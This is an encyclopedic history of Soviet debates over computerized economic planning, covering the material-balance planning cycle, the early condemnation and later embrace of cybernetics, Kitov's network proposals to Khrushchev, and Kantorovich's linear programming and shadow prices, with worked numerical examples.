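# Soviet debates over computerized economic planning and giving decisions to machines

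## How the Soviet economy was planned and why computers seemed to offer a remedy

From the 1950s to the 1980s, scientists, planners, economists and philosophers in the Soviet Union argued over whether computers should plan the national economy and take over decisions that officials had always made. The best-known proposal was the All-State Automated System (OGAS), a countrywide computer network for managing the economy. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov designed it, but the state never built it in the form he wanted. Supporters hoped for better plans and less waste. Opponents worried that people would lose control to machines, that some officials would lose power to others, and that the plans would be bad. Later writers often merge these worries.

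The Soviet Union had a command economy, in which state bodies rather than markets set most output targets, supplies and prices, and planners had to produce a plan every year. Economists had argued since 1920 over whether anyone could plan an economy rationally without market prices, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

### Who decided what

The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, approved each year's preliminary targets, according to Martin Spechler's encyclopedia entry *Control Figures*. According to a CIA analysis, Stalin personally made the major decisions on the level of economic activity.

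The Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, stood below the party leadership. Paul Gregory's *Bureaucracy, Economic* presents it as the body that turned party policy into economic law, could reverse any ministry's decision and made the key choices about who got which resources. According to Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* (1982), however, final decisions were made in the offices of the party's Central Committee, which had separate departments for heavy industry, machine-building, defence, chemicals, farming and other sectors. Kushnirsky, who had worked for almost fourteen years at the Ukrainian branch of a Gosplan research institute before emigrating, writes that after 1965 these offices gradually overtook the Council of Ministers as the highest economic authority. The two accounts are compatible if Gregory describes the formal order and Kushnirsky describes how it worked in practice.

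Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national plans and settled disputes between ministries. Kushnirsky recalls that its experts also spent much of their time compiling reports and surveys for party and government officials. Gossnab, the supply agency, planned deliveries in detail and ran warehouses. Each industrial ministry ran the enterprises in one branch of industry, such as coal or chemicals, and bargained with Gosplan on their behalf. The Central Statistical Administration collected economic data. At the bottom, the director of each enterprise received an output target and supply allocations, and was responsible for the result.

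### One planning round

The planners' main tool was the material balance, a table that sets the planned supply of one good against its planned uses. Susan Linz's *Material Balances* gives the rule that each table had to satisfy:

output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

In a market, a shortage raises the price until some buyers drop out or some sellers produce more. Soviet planners responded to a shortage by changing quantities and leaving the price as it was.

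The planning round began early in the year before the plan took effect. Gosplan worked out "control figures", which were rough targets for the main products, while the accounts for the previous year were still incomplete. The Politburo usually approved them in the summer. Ministries broke the targets down from some two or three hundred product groups into finer ones and passed them to the enterprises, which sent back requests for labour, energy, ore and parts. Officials at each level cut the requests, with some haggling, and in early autumn Gosplan tried to fit everything into one feasible plan, which it sent down as binding orders. Kushnirsky counts this as "one-and-a-half iterations", because the targets going down and the requests coming up make one full exchange of information, and the final orders make half of another. No second exchange was scheduled to check whether a factory could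 carry out its orders.

The hard part came in the autumn, when supply and demand in the balances did not match. A simplified economy with two goods shows why this was hard. Suppose that making a ton of steel takes one ton of coal, and producing a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel for things such as rails and pit machinery. Machine-builders want 80 tons of steel and households want 100 tons of coal. A plan for 100 tons of steel and 200 tons of coal exactly covers these demands and the amounts used in production. Then the leadership decides to give the machine-builders 9 more tons of steel.

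| Step | Steel output | Steel needed | Coal output | Coal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Machine-builders get 9 tons more | 100 | 109 | 200 | 200 |
| Planner adds 9 to the steel target | 109 | 109 | 200 | 209 |
| Planner adds 9 to the coal target | 109 | 109.9 | 209 | 209 |
| Planner adds 0.9 to the steel target | 109.9 | 109.9 | 209 | 209.9 |
| End of the chain | 110 | 110 | 210 | 210 |

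Each correction to one balance opens a smaller gap in the other. The corrections end with ten more tons of each good, although the leadership asked for nine tons of one. With two goods, anyone can solve the pair of equations directly. Soviet planners had thousands of goods and very little time. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a summary based on books by the economist Alec Nove and the political scientist Peter Rutland, repeats Nove's account of what a real change involved. Producing more oil in Siberia requires pipe, road-making machines, workers' houses and perhaps a railway line. These require steel, which requires ore and coking coal, and eventually more oil.

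The planner in the toy economy has a quicker option, which is to raise steel output to 109 and cut the households' coal from 100 tons to 91. Coal output stays at 200 and the steel needed for mining stays at 20, so both balances close in a single step. Linz describes Soviet planners doing much the same. When a good ran short, they restricted supplies to low-priority sectors, typically the ones serving consumers. A planner who could not trace a change through the whole table had a strong reason to impose the shortage on users whose output no other sector needed.

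Planners also coped by lumping goods together. Manove and Weitzman note that planners worked in tons of steel rather than in thousands of types and grades. Merchants and Mechanics puts the number of distinct Soviet goods at about 12 million and the number with a material balance at under 30,000. A balance for "men's footwear" could therefore show supply matching demand while the country ran out of work boots and had a surplus of casual shoes.

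Spechler judges that the legally binding enterprise plan was usually neither consistent nor optimal, even from the planners' own point of view. Merchants and Mechanics cites figures from Rutland that support this. A typical enterprise's plan went through six to ten major revisions during the year, and customers and suppliers regularly broke up to half of their delivery contracts. More than 70 percent of Soviet output went into making other goods, so one shortage caused others. Too little coking coal meant too little steel, and then too few stoves and refrigerators.

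### Why directors hid what they could do

The planners' calculations depended on figures from the enterprises, and directors had good reasons to send false ones. Meeting the output target could bring bonuses of up to 60 percent of the monthly wage, Linz writes, and planners set targets high relative to what a plant could produce. Directors who expected a high target under-reported capacity and over-ordered inputs. Kushnirsky lists other motives, including fear that higher officials would raise the target or cut supplies, and experience of deliveries arriving late, short or in poor condition.

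Gosplan's experts knew that plants understated their capacity and adjusted for it, which penalized honest reporting. Suppose a plant can make 100 machines, and planners add a tenth to whatever figure it reports. If the plant truthfully reports 100, it gets a target of 110, which it can't meet, and earns no bonus. If it reports 90, it gets a target of 99, which it can meet. Planners trusted last year's output more than any other figure, so they started from that and asked for somewhat more. Directors then learned not to beat the plan by much, since a good year would raise the next target.

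The reformers of 1965 tried to reward enterprises for being candid about how much they could produce. They set a higher bonus rate for output within the plan than for output above it, so that at any given level of production a director would have earned more by accepting the higher target. According to Kushnirsky, enterprises responded by setting even lower targets. They still faced penalties for missing an ambitious plan, and they could make up for the lower bonus rate by exceeding an easy target by a wider margin.

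Even when every report was true, planners could still get the wrong goods because they had asked for the wrong thing. A target had to name a unit, and directors produced whatever scored best in that unit. The standard examples appear in Merchants and Mechanics. Glassworks with a target in square metres made panes so thin that they shattered in the first storm. Steel mills with a target in tons rolled sheet so thick that customers had to machine it down. Truckers with a target in ton-kilometres took roundabout routes. Time's *Russia* has the most famous version, a nail factory that makes only tiny nails when planners count them and only big ones when planners weigh them, though the magazine presents it as a hypothetical and it reads like a joke.

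### Cybernetics and the diagnosis of bad information

Soviet scientists described these problems in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, the use of information about the results of one action to correct the next. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Wiener and his colleagues held that an animal keeping its balance and a gun tracking an aircraft also work by feedback, and that the same mathematics describes all three.

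Soviet planning can be described as a feedback loop in which Gosplan, the state planning committee, set targets, factories acted on them and reported back, and Gosplan adjusted. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) quotes Soviet cyberneticians who interpreted the whole economy as "a complex cybernetic system" with an enormous number of interconnected control loops. They proposed to make it run well by managing its flows of information, with regional computer centres that would gather, process and redistribute economic data. In these terms, the annual planning cycle gave Gosplan feedback only once a year, and the information was coarse and incomplete. If that was the problem, machines that collected and processed information quickly were the solution.

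The idea appealed to people with different aims. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, argues that the abstract and supposedly neutral mathematics attracted scientists tired of political oppression, while officials in Moscow saw it as a way to keep full control of information without Stalin's violence.

The diagnosis was partly right. The steel-and-coal problem is one of calculation, and by the 1950s economists had two methods for it. Input–output analysis treats all the balances as one set of equations, and linear programming searches for the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear formulas. The difficulty was the number of goods. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes roughly a third as many multiplications as the cube of that number. For 300 product groups, that means nine million multiplications, or fifteen minutes on a machine doing ten thousand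 a second. For 30,000 goods, it means nine trillion, which would take the same machine close to thirty years. Since most goods use only a few others directly, cleverer methods need far fewer multiplications. Even so, the job was too large for clerks with abacuses, though better computers could plausibly have done it.

The directors' false reports were a harder problem for computers to fix. Directors lied because of what happened to those who told the truth, and a faster network would still have carried padded requests to Moscow. The thin glass was not an information problem at all. Kushnirsky, who had spent years building computer models for Gosplan's institute, thought that outsiders overrated the planners' tools and underrated the rules they worked under. Where the principles do not work, he argued, nobody should expect that "a sage will do much better than a fool".

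### Recording, calculating, deciding

"Using computers in planning" could mean any of three jobs, and the Soviet debate is hard to follow without distinguishing them. A computer can record data, such as how much coal each mine reports and how much steel each mill has shipped. It can calculate options, for example that giving machine-builders nine more tons of steel requires either producing ten more tons of both goods or cutting households' coal by nine tons. Or it can decide, so that the order to cut households' coal goes out because the program selected it, without any official choosing it.

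People can object to letting computers make decisions, which raises the question of human control, and still welcome using them to record data. But recording can also seriously hurt an official's interests. Gregory points out that Gosplan valued independent data on norms and technology because it could check the ministries' requests against them. A ministry has less room to bargain when Gosplan can check its figures. Kushnirsky adds that the computerization of planning under way around 1980 was meant to centralize decisions further, even though people still made them.

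By Kushnirsky's account, Gosplan kept calculation separate from decision-making. The authorities never put a model's results directly into a plan, though they could take them into consideration, and researchers whose results Gosplan rejected risked losing their jobs. The separation is less clear when an official has only an afternoon to review a single computed option. The official who signs it has formally made the decision, but the people who wrote the program have settled most of it. Enthusiasts seldom specified how much they wanted machines to decide. According to Baltic Worlds, Aksel Berg, the engineer and admiral who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, promised in 1962 that machines would solve the problem of "continuous optimal planning and control", a phrase that could describe either a machine that advises Gosplan or one that replaces it.

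## 1950 to 1961: cybernetics is condemned, adopted and written into the party programme

A decade before Berg made his promise, the Soviet press was presenting cybernetics as an American fraud. The journalist Boris Agapov made one of the first attacks in 1950, in an article about the American Mark III computer for the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*. Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint the article in *Анатолий Иванович Китов*, a book marking the centenary of the computer pioneer Anatoly Kitov.

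Agapov wrote that some of the machines' Western admirers wanted stock-market tips, while others had lost faith in their politicians and wanted to replace them with machines, which could not take bribes or sell themselves to foreigners. He said a third group wanted robots to replace "dangerous" proletarians, so that American ships would no longer have to sail from Calais to Marseille looking for a port where they could unload grenades without trouble. Agapov also quoted a French magazine's prediction that robots would take ministers' seats in the cabinet and solve the nation's problems with faultless logic. He wrote that people who dreamed of this were pretending not to care who would set the robots in motion.

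Other critics soon joined in. Peters lists titles such as "Cybernetics—an American Pseudoscience" and "The Science of Modern Slaveholders". He also quotes the 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary, which accused cybernetics of aiming to replace "living, thinking man, fighting for his interests" with a machine, in industry and in war. According to Baltic Worlds, the critics charged that capitalists would replace striking workers with obedient machines, and soldiers who had a conscience with "indifferent metallic monsters".

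The abusive attacks on cybernetics contained an argument about delegation. A docker who won't unload grenades and a soldier who won't fire both limit what their superiors can do. Replacing them with machines removes that limit, even if the machines work perfectly. The critics feared that machines would obey their owners and so give them more power over everyone else, not that machines would escape their control.

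This argument applies whether or not the owner is a capitalist. A Soviet ministry that automated its offices would also have fewer people who could object to an order. Soviet authors avoided this conclusion by asserting, as Gerovitch (2001) describes in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, that computing served imperialism in a bourgeois society and upheld socialist values in a socialist one.

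The critics also contradicted themselves. They called cybernetics both a pseudo-science and a useful tool for building automatic weapons. If the theory had been nonsense, the weapons would not have worked and there would have been no reason to fear them. The critics also praised computers. Gerovitch quotes one who credited the machines with "completely flawless operation", and Agapov thought they ought to free people from the drudgery of sorting and counting.

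Gerovitch traces the confusion to two instructions that Soviet scientists had to follow at once: overtake Western science, above all in weapons, and criticize and destroy its ideology. Computer designers did both by not defending cybernetics against its critics and describing their own machines only as calculators. This protected their work but narrowed it. A small group in Kiev finished the first Soviet stored-program computer in December 1951, and it was immediately used for urgent military calculations. Comparing computers to brains or societies became dangerous.

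The critics may not have believed much of this. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign. He cites the Soviet information theorist Ilia Novik, who recalled that philosophers had attacked cybernetics with indifference and even fatigue. Peters thinks they were mainly attacking America.

### The defence of 1955

After Agapov's article, libraries took Wiener's *Cybernetics* off their open shelves, but some secret military libraries kept it. In 1951 Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer of about thirty, read a copy at the design bureau that was building one of the first Soviet computers. He became convinced that such machines could do far more than arithmetic and wrote an article arguing this.

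The article did not appear until 1955, two years after Stalin's death. A contributor to Shilov and Kitov's book writes that the ideology department of the party's Central Committee first required public lectures on the subject, which Kitov and the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov gave in Moscow and Leningrad. Kitov also brought in a more eminent co-author, Sergei Sobolev, who directed the mathematical work on nuclear weapons at the Institute of Atomic Energy. The article came out in *Voprosy filosofii* (*Questions of Philosophy*), which two years earlier had published an attack entitled "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?". A second defence, by the philosopher Ernst Kolman, appeared in the same issue.

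In their article (English translation in Flores 2022, *Soviet Cybernetics*), Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov answered the fear of replacement by calling the computer a tool that would no more replace the brain than an excavator replaces hands. They argued that because a mathematician writes the program, the machine's apparent thinking comes from what people have put into it, even when it chooses its next step from the results so far or alters parts of the program. They also noted that a brain keeps working when single cells die, whereas one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a computer.

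They then wrote that the tool would free people from the "most primitive and monotonous forms of thinking", such as calculation, formal proof, drawing up train timetables, and planning transport, supply and production. Planning is a surprising example. Much of Gosplan's work on supply was monotonous, but a planner who cut households' coal to make more steel was choosing between two groups of people, which is not calculation.

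Elsewhere in the article they described a machine that makes decisions. In what they called optimum regulation, a computer receives data on the state of a system, calculates how it would behave under several methods of control, and selects the best by a criterion such as the shortest time. If necessary, it also changes the settings of the control system. People must first describe the task in mathematical terms and supply the criterion. The three authors did not discuss who would supply the criterion for an economy.

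They answered the political charge in political terms, writing that automation in a socialist society makes work easier and more productive. They also used the campaign's suspicion of America to defend cybernetics, suggesting that reactionaries abroad might have hyped it on purpose to put Soviet scientists off a field their country needed.

### What Wiener had warned about

Wiener shared some of his Soviet critics' fears. He expected a second industrial revolution that would "devalue the human brain", as Baltic Worlds quotes him, and leave a person of average ability with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He did not believe that the free market would find a stable balance. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov pointed out that the press had accused Wiener of wanting what he warned against, and that his remedy was a society that valued human life for itself rather than as something to buy and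 sell.

Some of Wiener's warnings also applied to the Soviet Union. He thought that control over the means of communication destabilized a society more than anything else, and he wrote that Russia had had its Berias as America had its McCarthys. (Lavrenty Beria had run Stalin's secret police, and Senator Joseph McCarthy led a hunt for communists.) A state that gathers all economic information into one network gains much of that control. Wiener was also cautious about applying his mathematics to society. The 1955 article itself says he believed that societies seldom stay stable long enough for statistical methods to work, and that some social forces escape mathematical analysis. Soviet cyberneticians adopted his theory of feedback with much more confidence than he had in applying it to society.

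In May 1960, Wiener (1960) warned of a different danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, that a machine may follow its rules at the expense of what people want. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* reproduces his central example, a machine that plays war games. If its rules for victory do not match what a country wants, it may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because the broom he set to fetch water does not stop.

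The machine in this example carries out instructions that are wrong. It does not rebel or serve a wicked owner. Soviet planners had already met the same problem without a computer, when the glassworks made panes that were too thin. Wiener visited the Soviet Union the month after the paper appeared, and Peters writes that his hosts could welcome him almost as a prophet coming home.

### Kitov writes to Khrushchev

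By the late 1950s Kitov was deputy head of the Ministry of Defence's Computing Centre No. 1, which he had founded. The centre calculated trajectories for missiles and the first satellites. In a 1958 brochure, since digitized by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, he proposed joining the country's large computing centres into one state network to solve production and planning problems. On 7 January 1959 he sent the brochure and a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

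Shilov and Kitov's book prints the letter. Kitov wrote that the Central Committee's policies were entirely right and often failed only because the bodies that carried them out were so imperfect. He listed faults in planning, accounting, supply, staffing and the use of money. He said campaigns to cut the number of officials had achieved little, because offices abolished posts that were already vacant or the dismissed officials found similar jobs elsewhere. He added that the country lost far more through bad management than it could save on salaries. He proposed moving from "manual and personal" management to automated systems built on computers.

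Kitov wanted to do this in stages. Computers would go first to the largest enterprises, ministries and regional economic councils. Communication lines would then link the computers into groups, which would eventually form a single national system. He expected the system to make some departments unnecessary, but insisted that nobody should shrink or close a department until the electronic system replacing it was working reliably.

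Under this scheme the party leadership would still set policy, and machines would take over much of the work between a decision in Moscow and its execution in a factory. The letter did not distinguish between calculations that computers would perform and decisions that they would make. However, the plan to close whole departments implies that many decisions would no longer go through an official.

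Kitov warned that automation and the resulting job cuts would meet "a certain opposition", and that the project would fail if institutions could decide for themselves whether they needed automating. He therefore asked for a special state body with wide powers. It would inspect ministries, offices and enterprises, draw up plans to automate and reorganize them, and enforce compliance. It would also run the network of computing centres. The historians A. V. Kuteinikov and V. V. Shilov, who introduce the letter in the centenary volume, argue that the leadership could never have created such a body, because it would have reduced party organs at every level to a secondary role.

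### The first answer

Khrushchev's office passed the letter to Leonid Brezhnev, then a secretary of the Central Committee, who called Kitov in. Kitov described the meeting to a colleague many years later. Brezhnev told him that when problems came up, the party brought together leading workers and collective farmers, talked everything over with them and made a decision. Kitov asked whether Brezhnev would also send for workers and farmers if he fell ill, or would go to specialists who knew how to treat him.

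The reply is quick and fair on method, since farmers had no special skill in solving large systems of equations, but it is weaker on aims. A doctor and patient usually agree that the patient should get well, but Soviet households and machine-builders had no such agreement about coal. A mathematician had no better claim than a farmer to settle the matter.

The letter had some effect. According to V. P. Isaev, who worked with Kitov, the party and government set up a commission under Berg, which approved the initiative. Kuteinikov and Shilov note that researchers have yet to study the commission's papers. In June 1959 the Central Committee instructed Gosplan and other agencies to approve a plan for bringing electronics into every branch of the economy, and the two historians think Kitov's letter may have prompted this. In a short biography in Flores's collection, Yury Revich writes that Kitov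 received no response, which does not fit Kitov's account of meeting Brezhnev.

Kitov failed on his main point, and the leadership published nothing about a national system. The economic targets that the party congress adopted a few weeks after his letter mentioned computers only for use in production, to choose and maintain the best settings for a technical process. Khrushchev had similarly called for fully automatic plants in 1956. The leaders were willing to let machines run factory processes but had not yet agreed to use them in ministries.

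### The Red Book

In the autumn of 1959 Kitov wrote to Khrushchev again, enclosing a proposal of about 200 pages that became known as the Red Book. He opened by sharply criticizing senior officials, above all the heads of his own ministry, for being slow to develop and use computers. He then called for a single state network of computing centres that would handle both economic and defence tasks in peacetime and switch entirely to defence in an emergency. Revich adds that the main centres were to sit in protected bunkers and that users would work with them remotely.

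The plan to share computers had a practical basis. According to Gerovitch, the first Soviet digital computers were used almost exclusively for large military calculations, so to get powerful machines soon, civilian planners would have to borrow them from the armed forces. Revich presents combined military and civilian use as a way to save money.

The Central Committee sent the project to the Ministry of Defence, which Kitov had just criticized. Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky chaired a commission to examine it, and Kitov defended the plan before about twenty people, most of them officers. He recalled in a 1996 interview that they told him the army would not do any economic work. The commission then rejected the proposals as irrational, saying that military and civilian tasks should not be mixed.

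Kitov did not believe this was the real reason. He thought powerful people disliked the plan because computers might leave many of them with nothing to do. Revich also blames Kitov's manners, since Kitov had gone over his superiors' heads and begun by insulting them. Revich suggests, too, that the idea of a machine directing people on such a scale was too unfamiliar, though he names nobody who raised that objection. The reasons Kitov attributed to the officers do not include a fear of losing control to machines.

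All of this comes from Kitov or from writers who admire him, and his son Vladimir co-edited the centenary volume, so the officers' case is probably stronger than these sources make it look. The officers had secrets to keep, and sharing machines with civilian users would have made that harder. Isaev remembers that Kitov's centre ran its most sensitive jobs at night, with patrol cars watching the approaches. The emergency switch was also a weak point in the design, because it would have taken away the planners' computers at the outbreak of war, just when they had to redirect the whole of industry. Kitov's explanation could still be right, since the commission may have had good reasons for refusing the plan and also been glad to be rid of it.

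The party expelled Kitov and the ministry dismissed him from his post, a harsh penalty for a rejected technical proposal. He later had to leave the army too. Revich likens expulsion from the party in those years to a "civil execution" and writes that it barred Kitov from senior positions. But Kitov kept working, and by the mid-1960s he was introducing computerized management at the Ministry of the Radio Industry.

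### Berg's council and the programme of 1961

Kitov lost his post in 1960, but that same year the party's theoretical journal *Kommunist* published an article by Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov on using electronics to manage the economy. As an admiral and academician, Berg could protect people far better than Kitov, a colonel, could protect himself. Baltic Worlds reports that researchers in fields that had fared badly under Stalin were able to work under Berg's council on cybernetics by renaming their fields. Mathematical economics, for example, became "economic cybernetics".

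In October 1961, just before the party's Twenty-Second Congress, the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, edited by Berg. The book promised benefits from computers in medicine, transport, production and economics, and included a chapter by Kitov on managing the national economy. The congress then adopted a new party programme, which declared that cybernetics, computers and control systems would be "widely applied" in industry, building, transport, research, planning, accounting, statistics and management. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

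The programme went beyond the 1959 targets, as the party now officially wanted computers in offices as well as on the shop floor. But it listed where computers would be useful without specifying what they would do there. An official could comply by buying a machine to add up the payroll, while Kitov could read the passage as support for a national system that replaced whole departments. Baltic Worlds finds that government officials stayed sceptical about any radical reform of economic management, and the wording did not require them to attempt one.

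The country also had very few computers to keep the promise with. Soviet industry had built only seven Strelas, its first computer to go into series production, and Kitov's centre and the nuclear programme's mathematicians each had one. A Strela did two or three thousand operations a second. Even if all seven had shared the work perfectly and done nothing else, they would have needed well over ten years to balance 30,000 goods by ordinary elimination, and the plan was due every year.

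More computers followed, but the shortage lasted. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 for a congress on automatic control. He judged that Soviet researchers understood the principles well enough and were only moderately behind the West, and he expected them to advance quickly if they got priority in using the machines. In 1968, according to Baltic Worlds, all of Lithuania had nine computers. In 1963 the state founded an institute in Moscow to develop a computerized management system for the national economy. The institute did not get its first computer until 1967, and had to install it in a local high school because it had no building of its own.

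## Optimal planning: Kantorovich's mathematics and the quarrel over who sets the goal

The mathematics that reformers hoped to run on these scarce computers predated them. In 1938 engineers from the Plywood Trust, a group of state factories, brought a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a 26-year-old professor of mathematics in Leningrad. They had eight machines for peeling logs into veneer and five kinds of wood, and some machines were better at peeling certain woods. The plan fixed each wood's share of the output, and the engineers wanted to divide the machines' time to produce as much as possible in those proportions.

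Ordinary calculus fails here because it looks for the point where a curve levels off, and the best plan lies at a corner of the set of possible plans. Kantorovich put the number of cases to check at about a billion. He published a much shorter method in the 1939 booklet *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (English translation 1960). With it, a typical problem took five or six hours by hand. For the plywood factories, the method gave 5 percent more veneer than the simplest plan, in which every machine peeled all five woods in the required proportions.

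The gain was modest, but nobody would have found it by looking for idle machines. In another of his examples, three excavators must complete three kinds of earthwork. The best division takes 282 hours and an unlucky one takes 322, although in both cases every excavator works without a break and meets its norm.

Kantorovich thought most such problems did not arise under capitalism, where owners made whatever paid best. A Soviet enterprise had to deliver each product in the proportions the state had set. So in 1939 he took the goal from the plan and looked only for the best way to reach it.

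### Two plants, two parts

His method belongs to what Americans, who developed the same mathematics independently in the 1940s, named linear programming. The general problem is:

maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0

Here x is the list of quantities the planner can choose, and c lists how much one unit of each adds to the goal. The list b contains the limits, such as the machine-hours or tons of steel available. The table A lists how much of each limited resource one unit of each activity uses. The last condition rules out negative quantities.

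In a two-plant example, plant A can make 6 of part X or 3 of part Y in a day, and plant B can make 4 of either. The parts are useful only in pairs of one X and one Y. If each plant makes its own pairs, A spends a third of its day on X, B spends half, and each makes two pairs. But A gives up only half a Y for every X it makes, while B gives up a whole Y, so A should do most of the work on X.

| Plan | Xs | Ys | Complete pairs |
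|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant makes its own pairs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A makes only X, B makes only Y | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A spends 7/9 of its day on X and the rest on Y, B makes only Y | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

To write this as a linear programme, let z be the number of pairs, and let s and t be the shares of the day that A and B spend on X. The planner maximizes z subject to:

z − 6s − 4t ≤ 0 (no more pairs than Xs)

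z + 3s + 4t ≤ 7 (no more pairs than Ys)

with s and t between 0 and 1. Adding one third of the first line to two thirds of the second makes the s terms cancel and leaves z + (4/3)t ≤ 14/3. Since t cannot be negative, no plan can make more than 14/3 pairs, or about 4.67, and a plan can make that many only if B produces no X at all.

The weights in that sum, 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y, are the shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the best achievable result would rise with one more unit of something scarce. With one extra X, the plants could make 5 pairs, a third of a pair more than before. With one extra Y instead, they could make 5⅓. These values hold only for small changes. After two free Ys, plant A spends its whole day on X. A third free Y would add only half a pair, because plant B would have to make any additional X and would give up one Y for each.

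Kantorovich called these numbers "resolving multipliers" and found them by trial. The search can start with equal prices, at which A prefers to make X and B has no preference. Even if B makes only Y, the plants produce six Xs and four Ys, so the price of Y has to rise until A is willing to switch, which happens when a Y is worth two Xs. The mathematician then divides A's day so that the plants make as many Xs as Ys. The procedure resembles bidding in a market, except that the mathematician adjusts the prices on paper before production begins.

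If a planner announces the two prices and asks each plant to maximize the value of its output, B makes Y without any order, because its day is worth 8/3 making Y and only 4/3 making X. A's day is worth exactly 2 either way, so A has no reason to choose the right split. If A makes only X, the country gets four pairs and two useless Xs. If it makes only Y, there are seven Ys and no pairs. Adjusting the prices doesn't help, because A will make only X if a Y is worth slightly less than two Xs, and only Y if it is worth slightly more. Someone has to tell A to spend seven ninths of its day on X. The plywood plan had the same problem, where four machines kept to one wood all day and the other four divided their time between two.

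Kantorovich expected critics to say that factory data were too poor for such calculations. He replied that any plan needs the same data, and that errors average out. He wrote that the larger of two eggs may be rotten, but a person who picks the 500 largest out of a thousand will hardly go wrong.

That works well for careless measurement but poorly for the padded reports that Gosplan received, which were biased in one direction. If A's director reports a capacity of three Xs instead of six, the calculation treats the plants as equally good at both parts. The "optimal" plan is then 3½ pairs, fewer than the plants would make separately if both directors reported honestly. If the plan assigns A three Xs, A needs only half the day to make them.

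### Cutting steel at the Egorov plant

The booklet also dealt with cutting materials. In one example, a builder needs 100 sets of boards in three lengths and has timber 7.4 metres long. Cutting one set from each piece uses 100 pieces and leaves 90 metres of scrap. Kantorovich's combination of three cutting patterns needs only 90 pieces and leaves 16 metres.

Kantorovich and the mathematician V. A. Zalgaller wrote a book developing this method, and Zalgaller tried to introduce it at the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, retells the story from an earlier article by the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen. The plant halved its scrap, which left steelworks in the region short of scrap to melt down. Party officials in Leningrad then summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy. The military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme.

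The complaint makes little sense for the economy as a whole. If the plant builds the same number of cars with a ton less scrap, it also needs a ton less sheet steel, so the steelworks lose a ton of input but have a ton less to deliver. The complaint does make sense for a steelworks that loses scrap but keeps the same output target, which happened because nobody had recalculated the larger plan when one factory improved its own.

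A colleague remembered a similar conflict on a smaller scale, though the story is second-hand. According to Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, proposals for optimal cutting clashed with bonuses for collecting more waste for recycling, because staff who earned money from scrap had no reason to want less of it.

Vershik's own memoir contradicts his conclusion that the Soviet system was "organically unable to accept any innovations". Around 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to work out new taxi fares. He put 15 to 20 mathematicians on the job for a week, and in 1961 the state adopted their recommendations, including an initial charge for every ride. Vershik says their predictions of how demand would respond were accurate. Taxi fares may have been easier to reform because the state could change them by decree without upsetting other enterprises' supply plans.

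### The prices and Marx

Nobody at the Egorov plant could know whether saving sheet was worth the loss of scrap unless both had prices that took account of the rest of the economy. Kantorovich reached this conclusion early, and in 1942 he finished a longer work that extended the method from the factory to the nation. Sobolev, who later co-wrote the 1955 defence of cybernetics, sent it to Gosplan.

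*In the service of plenty*, a history of Kantorovich's career, describes the official response to the manuscript. At a meeting in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii said that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, wrote that Gosplan could make no practical use of the proposals. Kantorovich became depressed and gave up economics for years, believing it was dangerous to continue.

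Kantorovich tried again after Stalin's death. In a 1954 letter to the prime minister, Leningrad University promised that his methods would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent. Starovsky and a Gosplan economist, Gennady Sorokin, refused. They said that the calculation would need more information and computing than anyone had, and that his prices were incompatible with the labour theory of value. They did accept the methods for transport and for cutting materials, as long as only local and industrial planners used them.

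According to the labour theory of value, which Soviet economists took from Marx, a good is worth the labour that society needs to produce it. The two-plant example shows why they thought the calculated prices conflicted with this theory. Suppose both plants employ the same number of workers. At plant B an X and a Y take equal amounts of labour, yet the calculation makes a Y worth two Xs. If the finished product instead requires two Xs for every Y, plant A switches entirely to X, plant B divides its day between the two parts, and they become equally valuable. The workers are as fast as before, but the price has changed because the state wants a different mixture of goods.

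Equipment also gets a price. A day at plant B adds 8/3 pairs and a day at plant A adds 2, although both plants have the same number of workers. Gardner writes that Kantorovich put prices on land, water and forests, which planners had treated as free. In 1964 the economists Kronrod and Boyarsky argued that counting such things as sources of value alongside labour would produce a theory in "glaring contradiction with economic reality".

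Kantorovich replied partly by renaming the resolving multipliers "objectively determined valuations". Gardner explains that "objectively determined" was meant to distinguish them from Western theories of subjective value, and "valuations" from Marx's values. Vershik remarks that Marxists were defenceless against the word "objectively".

Kantorovich's 1942 work came out in 1959 as *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, with most of the mathematics in appendices. In it he argued that Marx had never put numbers on "socially necessary" labour, that finding those numbers was an optimization problem, and that only a socialist economy could solve it for a whole country.

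Viktor Novozhilov, an economist in Leningrad, reformulated the problem as minimizing the total labour needed to produce given quantities of final goods. The shadow price of a good is then measured in hours of work, like a labour value, but it also reflects scarcity. It is the extra labour the whole economy would need to supply one more unit, including the extra labour other producers need when making that unit ties up a scarce machine.

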